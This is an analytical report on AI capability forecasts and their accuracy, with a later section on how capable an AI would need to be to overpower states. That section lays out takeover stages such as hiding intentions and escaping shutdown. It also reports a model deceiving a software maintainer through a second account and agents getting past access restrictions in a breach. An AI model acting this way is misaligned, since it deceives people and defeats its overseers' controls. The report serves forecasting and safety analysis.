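A scaling law relates performance to compute, but governments and defenders mostly need to know when models will cross a threshold. Since early 2025, forecasters have made enough dated predictions to compare with what happened. Most expected high test scores to come later than they did. They overestimated AI on some other questions, including how much it would help novices in a laboratory.

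METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gave the first estimate of how fast time horizons were growing, and AISI later made similar estimates for cyber tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra withdrew a personal forecast seven weeks after making it. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025 and has changed its dates several times since. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is the latest revision. The table also includes two surveys of experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions).

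| Forecast made | Quantity | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology experts, before April 2025 | When a model matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | After 2030, according to most | April 2025, at least five years sooner |
| METR, March 2025 | Doubling time of the 50% horizon | About 7 months | About 3.6 months in November 2026 |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Best score on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025 | 85% | About 75%; models needed three to seven more months |
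| Experts and superforecasters, second half of 2025 | Share of novices with AI who complete three laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% |
| AISI, November 2025 | Doubling time of the 80% cyber horizon | 8 months | 4.7 months by February 2026 |
| AISI, February 2026 | The same | 4.7 months | Two models far above the trend by May |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | Up to 27 hours in November, on new tasks |
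| Cotra, March 2026 | The same | Over 100 hours | The same |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | How much AI speeds up AI progress by November 2026 | At most a 4% chance of 1.7 times or more | About 1.7 times |

### The time-horizon trend

In March 2025, METR found that the best AI models' 50% horizon, the human working time of tasks they complete half the time, had doubled about every seven months for six years. It predicted that in under five years, AI agents would complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

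The best horizon at the time was about an hour, so a seven-month doubling time would have brought it to about 7 hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) instead reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The five-year prediction runs until early 2030, but 27 hours is already more than three working days.

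According to the post *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report mentioned that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but the evidence for this came from only six models. Readers who extrapolated the headline doubling time of seven months were therefore using the slower of two available trends.

When METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, it recalculated the doubling time for several periods. The table gives the results in days.

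| Models released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 | 197 |
| From 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| From 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The task set for METR's Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. On the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimates for newer models rose. These changes made the trend line steeper and shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023, although the models themselves had not changed. The top figure for Time Horizon 1.1 still uses the original estimates for the three oldest models.

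The starting year affects the doubling time more than the choice of tasks does. With the new tasks, starting in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time by more than half, while changing the tasks shortens it by at most about a fifth.

Some of the fast growth since 2024 may come from the easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian identified between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. A trend that starts in 2024 covers part of that stretch, since GPT-4o had a horizon of about 6 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about an hour. But the easy stretch can't explain the later growth, which was all above it. METR (2026) reported in January that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since its original paper, which is a doubling every three and a half months.

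*METR Time Horizons* predicted early in 2026 that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 because developers had been rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning and probably couldn't continue for much more than a year. METR's November figure shows no slowdown so far, but the prediction runs through 2027.

The trend may also be specific to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI, too, found that AI progress had accelerated, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers can easily train models. Horizons for laboratory work or deception, where success is harder to check, may be growing more slowly.

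### How precise a horizon is

In February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. Going from 6 to 98 hours takes four doublings, or more than 14 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks hard enough to make the model fail. METR (2026) explained in its February progress report that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less.

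In March, METR corrected a mistake in regularization, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following random noise too closely. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones, according to METR (2026). Opus 4.6's horizon fell to about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

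The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts. If METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as individuals' times typically differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3.

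METR published its own list of limitations in January, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds more. These affect threshold dates most:

- A model with a 20-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 20 hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.
- The people METR times are new to the task. A 2-hour task is what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who knew the project would probably be faster.
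- The tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring. Models do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when evaluators judge the work as a whole.
- Horizons differ between fields. METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.
- METR doesn't test every leading model, and each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. In May 2026 it had no estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

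### AISI's cyber trend

AISI calculates a horizon for cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a single system. The horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. To measure task length, AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

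In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 had been 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes in September 2025. Doubling every 8 months would raise that to 32 minutes by the end of May 2026, and doubling every 4.7 months would raise it to 52. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best cyber model of its time, but even a model with four times its horizon would have reached only about three and a half hours at the faster rate. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

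Six tasks are too few to show how much further the model could go, and the longest of them takes 12 hours. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

The next two models departed from the trend behind the February estimate, although the estimate had looked robust. Leaving out any one model had kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's software results for the same period had implied 4.2 months. Both checks tested only how well the trend fitted past models.

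AISI calls the curve "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". It also warns that the evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold, or how well these abilities would work against defended systems. A doubling time gives a date only if someone has worked out which horizon a harm requires, and AISI has not done this for any harm.

### Cotra's two forecasts

On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The longest horizon measured at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised the figure slightly because growth might have sped up.

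Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours only a few weeks later. Cotra notes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the model at least sometimes solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and reliably solved four. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and the new guess was over 100 hours.

Nobody can say with confidence whether Cotra's first forecast was better than the one that replaced it. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the first and far below the second, but METR measured it on new, harder tasks, and Cotra was predicting performance on tasks like the old ones. The two scales probably differ, because if they were the same, the rise from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would mean that horizons doubled only every eight months, far slower than METR's own estimate. Cotra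 had anticipated this problem and doubted that METR could create enough suitable tasks to measure horizons through the end of the year.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

AI 2027 described AI taking over all coding early in 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. Its first predictions to come due overestimated AI progress. In a discussion under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one commenter pointed out that the scenario required a SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by the end of August 2025, but the best was 75%. Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% in November, and Mythos Preview had passed 85% by the following April. Another commenter noted that the scenario had an 80% time horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes.

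*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded in February that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who wrote it, later raised this to about 75% with more data. Even at 65%, the events of the scenario's final year would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

The AI Futures Project also forecasts when AI will become an "automated coder", meaning that a leading developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, the group moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

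One reason was that Kokotajlo now expected horizons to double every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Another was that Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one. At a 4-month doubling time, the lower estimate alone brings the date forward by about six months. He based that estimate on judgement, since no one has measured what horizon an automated coder needs.

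By August, the group was less willing to rely on horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which finite horizon, if any, would correspond to an automated coder. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, and their forecast dates moved only slightly.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led to a much larger revision. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up, five months ahead of AI 2027. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance.

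All the forecasters in the group now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with this technology would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that this would happen before 2029. This large change in the forecast depends heavily on a report that outsiders can't fully check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

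### Biology forecasts that erred both ways

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most participants expected AI to take until after 2030 to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to fix problems in laboratory experiments. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had matched that team by April 2025, a few months after participants answered.

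The median expert also put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. By these estimates, a development that would make such an epidemic five times as likely came years earlier than the experts had expected.

Those estimates may have overstated what the test result meant for people in a laboratory. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the outcome of the trial with 153 novices before it was known. The trial measured how many novices completed three core tasks in reconstructing a virus. The median forecast was that 12% of novices with only the internet would complete them, and 27% of those who also had AI. In fact, 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the group with AI did, a difference small enough to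 be due to chance.

Knowledge of the subject did not help forecasters. The median virologist predicted 30% and 40%, while the median superforecaster predicted 8% and 16%. There were only 17 virologists, so the comparison is rough. After seeing the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The two surveys suggest that AI passed a difficult virology test sooner than experts expected, but that passing it helped novices less than they expected. Forecasts of harm can therefore be too early even when forecasts of test scores are too late. The forecasters now expect only 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeats the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These figures could also prove wrong, since the experts' forecasts for the virology test were at least five years too late.

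### From a trend to a date

Suppose a plan requires a 50% horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and the best model has a horizon of 20 hours. If horizons double every d months, the wait is

d × log₂(160/20) = 3d.

Three doublings take 10.8 months if each takes 3.6 months, and 21 months if each takes 7. Counting from early December 2026, models would reach the threshold in October 2027 at the faster rate or September 2028 at the slower one.

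METR originally estimated GPT-5's time horizon, in figures tdo cites, at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, a 5.5-fold difference. If the same ratio applies to the model with a 20-hour horizon, its 80% horizon is about 3 hours 40 minutes. If the plan needs an 80% success rate, reaching 160 hours would then take almost five and a half doublings instead of three.

| Doubling time | 50% success | 80% success |
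|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10.8 months (October 2027) | 19.6 months (July 2028) |
| 7 months | 21 months (September 2028) | 38.2 months (February 2030) |

Requiring the higher success rate adds about 9 months to the faster forecast and 17 to the slower one, assuming the 50% and 80% horizons keep growing at the same rate. METR finds that the two trends are very similar, but commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 had grown more slowly than its 50% horizon. If that continues, the delay will be longer.

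The 20-hour starting estimate is uncertain too. If it had the same relative margin of error as METR's corrected estimate for Opus 4.6, the true figure could be between about 9 and 110 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, the wait for a 50% success rate would be between 2 and 15 months.

The required horizon may be the hardest number to estimate. The date falls one doubling time later if the plan needs 320 hours, and one doubling time earlier if it needs 80. Cotra argues that very long projects are often collections of shorter tasks, so a team of agents that can each do 80 hours of work might complete a project of almost any length, with one agent dividing up the work for the others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. But if a plan divides easily, models could carry it out well before the calculated date.

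Messy real-world conditions could instead delay the threshold date. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If a plan were as messy as the work at OpenAI, the 33-fold gap would add five doublings, or 18 months at the faster rate. The delay could be longer, because Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

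How much of that delay applies depends on the plan. Searching a copy of a program for flaws is much like METR's tasks, which have a clear goal and a quick way to check the result. Breaking into a company whose staff notice and respond is closer to the messy work in Naam's data. Even two cyberattacks that would take an expert the same number of hours could therefore become feasible years apart.

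## How capable an AI would have to be to overpower human institutions

Taking power from states would be the longest harmful plan and would meet the strongest opposition. No company threshold covers it and no test comes close to measuring it, so people have had to argue from theory about how capable an AI would have to be. Four arguments have shaped the debate. They range from the claim that AI no cleverer than a skilled professional would be enough, given enough copies, to the claim that no level of intelligence would be enough by itself. All four are about whether an AI could win if it tried, which is a separate dispute from whether it would try.

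### Human-level AI in very large numbers

Karnofsky set the lowest bar in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He imagines an AI that can do whatever a person can do working remotely at a computer, and nothing more. Training it takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained it could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Google, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to fit more copies onto each machine.

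Karnofsky based his figure on a report by Ajeya Cotra about how much computing power human-level AI would need. The number is much smaller for today's language models. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and producing one token takes about 2N, so the compute used for training is enough to produce 3D tokens, three times as many as the model learned from. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, so the same compute would produce 45 trillion. A copy writing 10 tokens a second would produce 315 million in a year, so the compute is enough to run about 140,000 copies for a year. A model trained with 900 times the compute, with 30 times the parameters and 30 times the training tokens, could run about 4 million copies.

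Developers own more hardware than one training run needs, so the real number could be several times higher. Still, human-level AI of this kind would start out the size of a very large company's workforce and would have to grow a great deal to rival a country's population.

One objection is that the copies would run on computers that people own and can switch off. Karnofsky replies that people will spread AI throughout the economy because it is profitable, and may even give it control of robots and weapons. The copies could behave well until they had some computers that nobody could shut down, perhaps in buildings that human allies rented for them. He admits that this part is speculative.

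The argument also assumes that the copies would all work together to overthrow humanity, which Karnofsky grants for the sake of discussion. OpenAI's agents started leaving one another messages before the Hugging Face breach, so copies can cooperate without anyone planning it, but those agents were only trying to do well on a test. Copies of one model also share its weaknesses, so a defender who learned to recognize one hostile copy would have a good chance of recognizing the rest.

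### A superhuman system and an unknown crossing point

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI much more intelligent than people would defeat humanity, even though nobody can say how. They compare this to a chess game between a top program and an amateur, where a spectator can easily predict the winner but not the moves. They also tell a story about how an AI might take over, but present it as one possibility among many.

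Yudkowsky and Soares also think nobody can know in advance which AI will be the first that could overpower humanity. They argue that developers can study and correct AIs that are too weak to take over, but the first one strong enough will differ from all of those in that crucial respect. If the developers' methods fail on it, they won't get a second try. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a very low legal limit on computing power, with international monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than eight of the best from 2024. They concede that humanity might survive a higher limit.

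States start with armies, factories and power stations, while an AI starts with whatever access people have given it. A chess match is a poor model of a takeover because the two sides start with equal pieces. An amateur can beat a much better player who starts without most of their pieces. The chess comparison therefore doesn't show how much intelligence an AI would need to overcome the advantage states start with.

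Critics also point out that AI has usually taken years, and sometimes decades, to go from first managing a task to far surpassing people at it. A similar pace here would give developers time to study systems that are close to being able to overpower human institutions. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that extra time helps only if lessons from one system apply to the next, and that someone still has to run the first system capable of overpowering those institutions. Their argument is a strong reason for caution about a system far above human level, but it doesn't include a numerical threshold that evaluators could test for.

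### Automated research as the decisive threshold

The AI 2027 scenario, whose early predictions were too fast, puts the decisive threshold at the point where AI can do AI research without people. After that, each generation of AI helps build the next, and people have less and less time to notice a problem and respond. By spring 2027 in the scenario, the leading company runs 200,000 copies of its model, which do as much work as 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed. They only quadruple the pace of algorithmic progress, because the parts of research other than coding become a bottleneck.

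In the version that ends badly, the AI takes over in 2030, after governments and companies have let it build a large robot workforce. By then it has been superintelligent for more than two years. The outcome becomes hard to change at the threshold, well before the takeover.

This position depends on skill at AI research leading to skill at everything else. Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned that in *Ryan Greenblatt*, a summer 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview with the chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Patel argues that developers can easily build automatically scored practice exercises for coding, but not for persuading a president or running a company for years, so a model could become excellent at research and still be mediocre at politics.

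Greenblatt expects a model that has practised learning quickly in many settings to pick up politics or business on the job. But he also thinks an AI might not need those skills to transform the world if it were good enough at designing chips, factories and robots. Patel compared this to arriving in the 18th century with steamships and machine guns, when skill at speaking in parliament would hardly matter. This is a good answer to the point about politics, but it makes the plan depend on factories, which take years to build.

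### Power as a matter of access

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a single level of intelligence at which AI could take over. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors of a few thousand years ago but are far more powerful because they have better technology. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that defenders will have AI, and that an AI's power depends mainly on what people connect it to. People can limit that power by giving the AI only the access a task requires, monitoring it and building in ways to stop it.

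Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence helps without limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both skills would matter a great deal in a takeover.

A case from an AISI test fits their view. Greenblatt describes how Claude Mythos 5, during a cyber exercise with internet access, submitted malicious code to a public software project. When the maintainer refused it, the model created a second account to argue that the code was harmless, and the maintainer refused again. The model could write faster than any person and tried to deceive the maintainer, but the maintainer had the authority to decide whether to accept the code. But nobody had asked the model to deceive a stranger, and a similar attempt on a careless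 maintainer might have worked.

Critics reply that access controls work only if people use them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. But after an update in July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. The company took Grok down only briefly, and millions of people went on using it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that posting insults is far less dangerous than running a power station. The Hugging Face breach is a harder case for them because OpenAI had restricted its agents' access, and the agents got past the restrictions. The more often such restrictions fail, the more an AI's access depends on its intelligence, and the harder it is to treat the two as separate.

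### Copies, speed and quality

AI could be more capable than people by running as many copies, thinking faster or thinking better, a distinction the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in *Superintelligence* (2014). These advantages help with different parts of a takeover.

Copies let an AI do many things at once, but as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, ten people don't get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one. Copies also wouldn't give it many extra attempts to take power, because a failed attempt would usually alert everyone.

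Speed shortens only the thinking. If a fraction f of a project is thinking and an AI does that part s times as fast, the whole project goes

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times as fast. Suppose that 70% of the work of building a weapons factory is design and planning, and the other 30% is construction. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast as people would finish about 3.2 times as soon. Doubling its thinking speed again would raise that only to about 3.3.

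Quality is the hardest of the three to measure. A better thinker needs fewer experiments, makes fewer mistakes and may find a plan that slower or more numerous thinkers would never come up with. In the chaining formula, quality raises the chance of success at each step, so it matters most in a plan with many steps and only one attempt.

The table applies this to the stages that Karnofsky describes.

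| Stage | Copies | Speed | Quality | Physical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaving well until an opportunity comes | Harmful, since any copy might give the plan away | Little help | Judging when to act and what people can see | Almost none |
| Getting computers safe from shutdown | Spreading across many sites | Acting before people respond | Finding unexpected ways in | Chips, electricity and buildings |
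| Gaining money and allies | Working with many people at once | Some help in markets, little with people | Better offers and better judgement of character | The time people take to trust and decide |
| Acquiring physical force | Operating many machines | Faster design | Better designs and fewer failed tests | Materials, factories and construction time |
| Holding power against resistance | Running a whole economy | Faster reactions | Anticipating opponents | Energy, repairs and control of territory |

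The physical limits are strongest in the last two stages, but people may remove some of them. If companies have already built millions of robots and connected them to AI, a hostile system would have to take control of the robots, which is partly a software problem. The AI capability needed for a takeover would then fall as robots spread, even if the models stayed the same.

### From expert to superhuman

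If quality matters most, forecasters need to know how much a model must improve to go from matching a skilled person to clearly beating everyone. Greenblatt has made a rough estimate from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself board games. He measures ability in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's skill varies. A skilled Go player is about 2 standard deviations above the median, and the best of several hundred thousand players is about 4.5 above it. He counts a program as strongly superhuman if it is another 3 above that, at 7.5, so the gap between skilled and strongly superhuman is 5.5 standard deviations.

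AlphaZero's method gained perhaps 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute. If each tenfold increase adds g standard deviations, covering the distance of 5.5 standard deviations takes 10^(5.5/g) times the compute. Greenblatt's own estimate was 30 to 300 times the compute. He expects language models near the level of top experts to improve more slowly than AlphaZero's method did, by about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase.

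The table shows how much the results depend on that number. The last column assumes that effective training compute grows 15-fold a year, combining fivefold growth in compute with a threefold gain from better algorithms.

| Gain per tenfold increase in compute | Increase needed | Generations of 30-fold | Years at 15-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 24-fold | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 2 standard deviations | 560-fold | 1.9 | 2.3 |
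| 1.2 standard deviations | 38,000-fold | 3.1 | 3.9 |

At the slowest assumed rate, a model that is only skilled at the GPT-5 level would become strongly superhuman at about the GPT-8 level of compute. At the fastest rate, AlphaZero's, it would take one generation. Going from GPT-5-level to GPT-7-level is a 900-fold increase in compute, which would be more than enough at AlphaZero's rate and would get about two thirds of the way there at the slowest.

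These figures come from a game with fixed rules and a clear winner, so they are a weak guide to diplomacy or war. They also compare a program with one person. An AI that tried to overpower a state would face organizations of thousands or millions of people, many of them with their own AI, so a margin of 3 standard deviations over the best individual might not be enough.

Greenblatt's estimate came out of a debate with Steven Byrnes, who expects the distance to be tiny. Byrnes thinks superintelligence will come from a different, more brain-like kind of AI than language models. Once such an AI does something impressive that language models can't, he expects superintelligence to take at most about 30 more person-years of research. He reads AI 2027 as allowing millions of person-years. Greenblatt objects that developers would build cruder versions of the new method first, and that these would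 show up as ordinary progress. If Byrnes is right, a table based on today's models would give no warning of superintelligence.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Faster AI progress would shorten the times in the table, which is why METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, had such an effect on forecasters. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own composite index of test scores, models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

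The estimate depends on METR's choice of analysis, since other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. With a rate of 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 in extra progress, which matches the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues calculated. With a rate of 1.4, the speed-up from AI is about 1.3-fold.

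METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but other causes are possible. Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress on three of four measures of AI ability had sped up relative to a steady trend from 2023, apparently because of reasoning models. People invented reasoning models, so progress can speed up without AI doing the research. Reasoning models are a less likely explanation for the later speed-up METR studied, because its comparison period already includes their first year. METR also found that AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might do so soon.

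Anthropic's threshold for AI research is an observed or expected doubling of the pace. Cotra notes that it applies only if the acceleration is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic's public position changed quickly. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though less than twofold. In a private version of its report, the company's central estimate was just below 2, and it allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

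METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. At the start of November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it might imminently meet its threshold, and an amended filing on 10 November stated that it had done so. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. The policy allows this, and it is the cautious way to apply a threshold, but the announcement is therefore a forecast and adds little to METR's measurements.

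Cotra argues that doubling the rate of progress requires far more than doubling the work of researchers. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms, and only algorithmic progress has sped up. If the two had contributed equally before, algorithmic progress would have to triple to double the total, since 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for this speedup. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup, or four to nine times.

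Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate of the speed-up in labour to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times. Cotra stresses that the estimate is very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption about experiments. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, a 2.5-fold improvement in algorithms would take about four times the labour instead of six. On any of these assumptions, researchers have become many times as productive but progress has only doubled, so a similar increase in an AI's thinking power might increase its power over the world by much less.

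### Whether the acceleration feeds on itself

A single doubling of the pace would shorten forecasts by a few years at most. The AI 2027 scenario depends on a stronger effect, in which each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If the first doubling of AI's ability takes six months and each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, ten doublings take a little over two years. If they all take six months, ten take five years. If ideas get harder to find and each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, ten take 13 years.

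Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates three links in this feedback loop: better AI has to supply more research labour, more labour has to produce more research despite limited computing power, and more research has to produce better AI. He has become much more confident in the first link. On the second, he thinks a doubling without extra computing power disproves the view that limited computing power would block almost any acceleration. Computing power could still become a bottleneck later, and Davidson considers an intelligence explosion far from inevitable.

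Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

### Forecasters in 2026

Greenblatt told Patel that he expected AI to fully automate AI research in about 2030 or 2031, followed by four or five years' worth of progress in a single year. At the 15-fold rate above, that much progress is enough to go from skilled to strongly superhuman, even at 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. This fits his view that AI would beat people at essentially every job within about a year of automating research. His median date for AI reaching that level was 2033.

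Patel doubted that the jump would be so large. Companies have spent billions of dollars on examples and exercises written by human experts, and he thought this data explained much of the recent progress. An AI shut inside a laboratory would not have similar data on running a chip factory or passing a law. Greenblatt answered that developers spend perhaps 10 to 20 times as much on computing as on data, and that AI now does much of the work of building training exercises. His first point is weak, because an input can be essential even if little is spent on it. Patel gave the example of oil, which is a small share of the economy, but the economy would stop without it.

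Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026) that he had changed his mind about how soon superintelligence will arrive, largely because AI had advanced so fast in mathematics. Earlier in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

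The speedup METR found was also larger than Greenblatt had expected. He had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people were surprised, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar acceleration.

The researcher Ege Erdil remains more sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. Erdil has argued for years that computing power and experiments limit research more than the supply of researchers does.

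| Forecaster | When in 2026 | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Summer | Full automation of AI research | 2030 or 2031 |
| Greenblatt | Summer | AI better than people at essentially every job | 2033 |
| Patel | November | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November | Full automation | 2040 |
| Erdil | November | An intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any expert | 20% chance before 2029 |

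The dates are not directly comparable because the milestones differ. Even the most sceptical of the three gives a one-in-five chance of AI that surpasses every expert within about two years. Companies accept costly safeguards against other harms at far lower levels of risk. These dates are not forecasts of a takeover, which would also require an AI with that goal and access to the physical world.

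### What evidence would change their minds

The most important disagreement for the capability threshold is over returns to intelligence, or how much extra power an AI gets from thinking better. Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's main predictions would be wrong if AI systems clearly beat teams of trained people at forecasting world events and persuaded people to act against their own interests much more often than skilled negotiators can. If scores on those tasks stayed near the best human level while mathematical ability kept rising, Yudkowsky and Soares would have much less reason to think that a smarter system must win.

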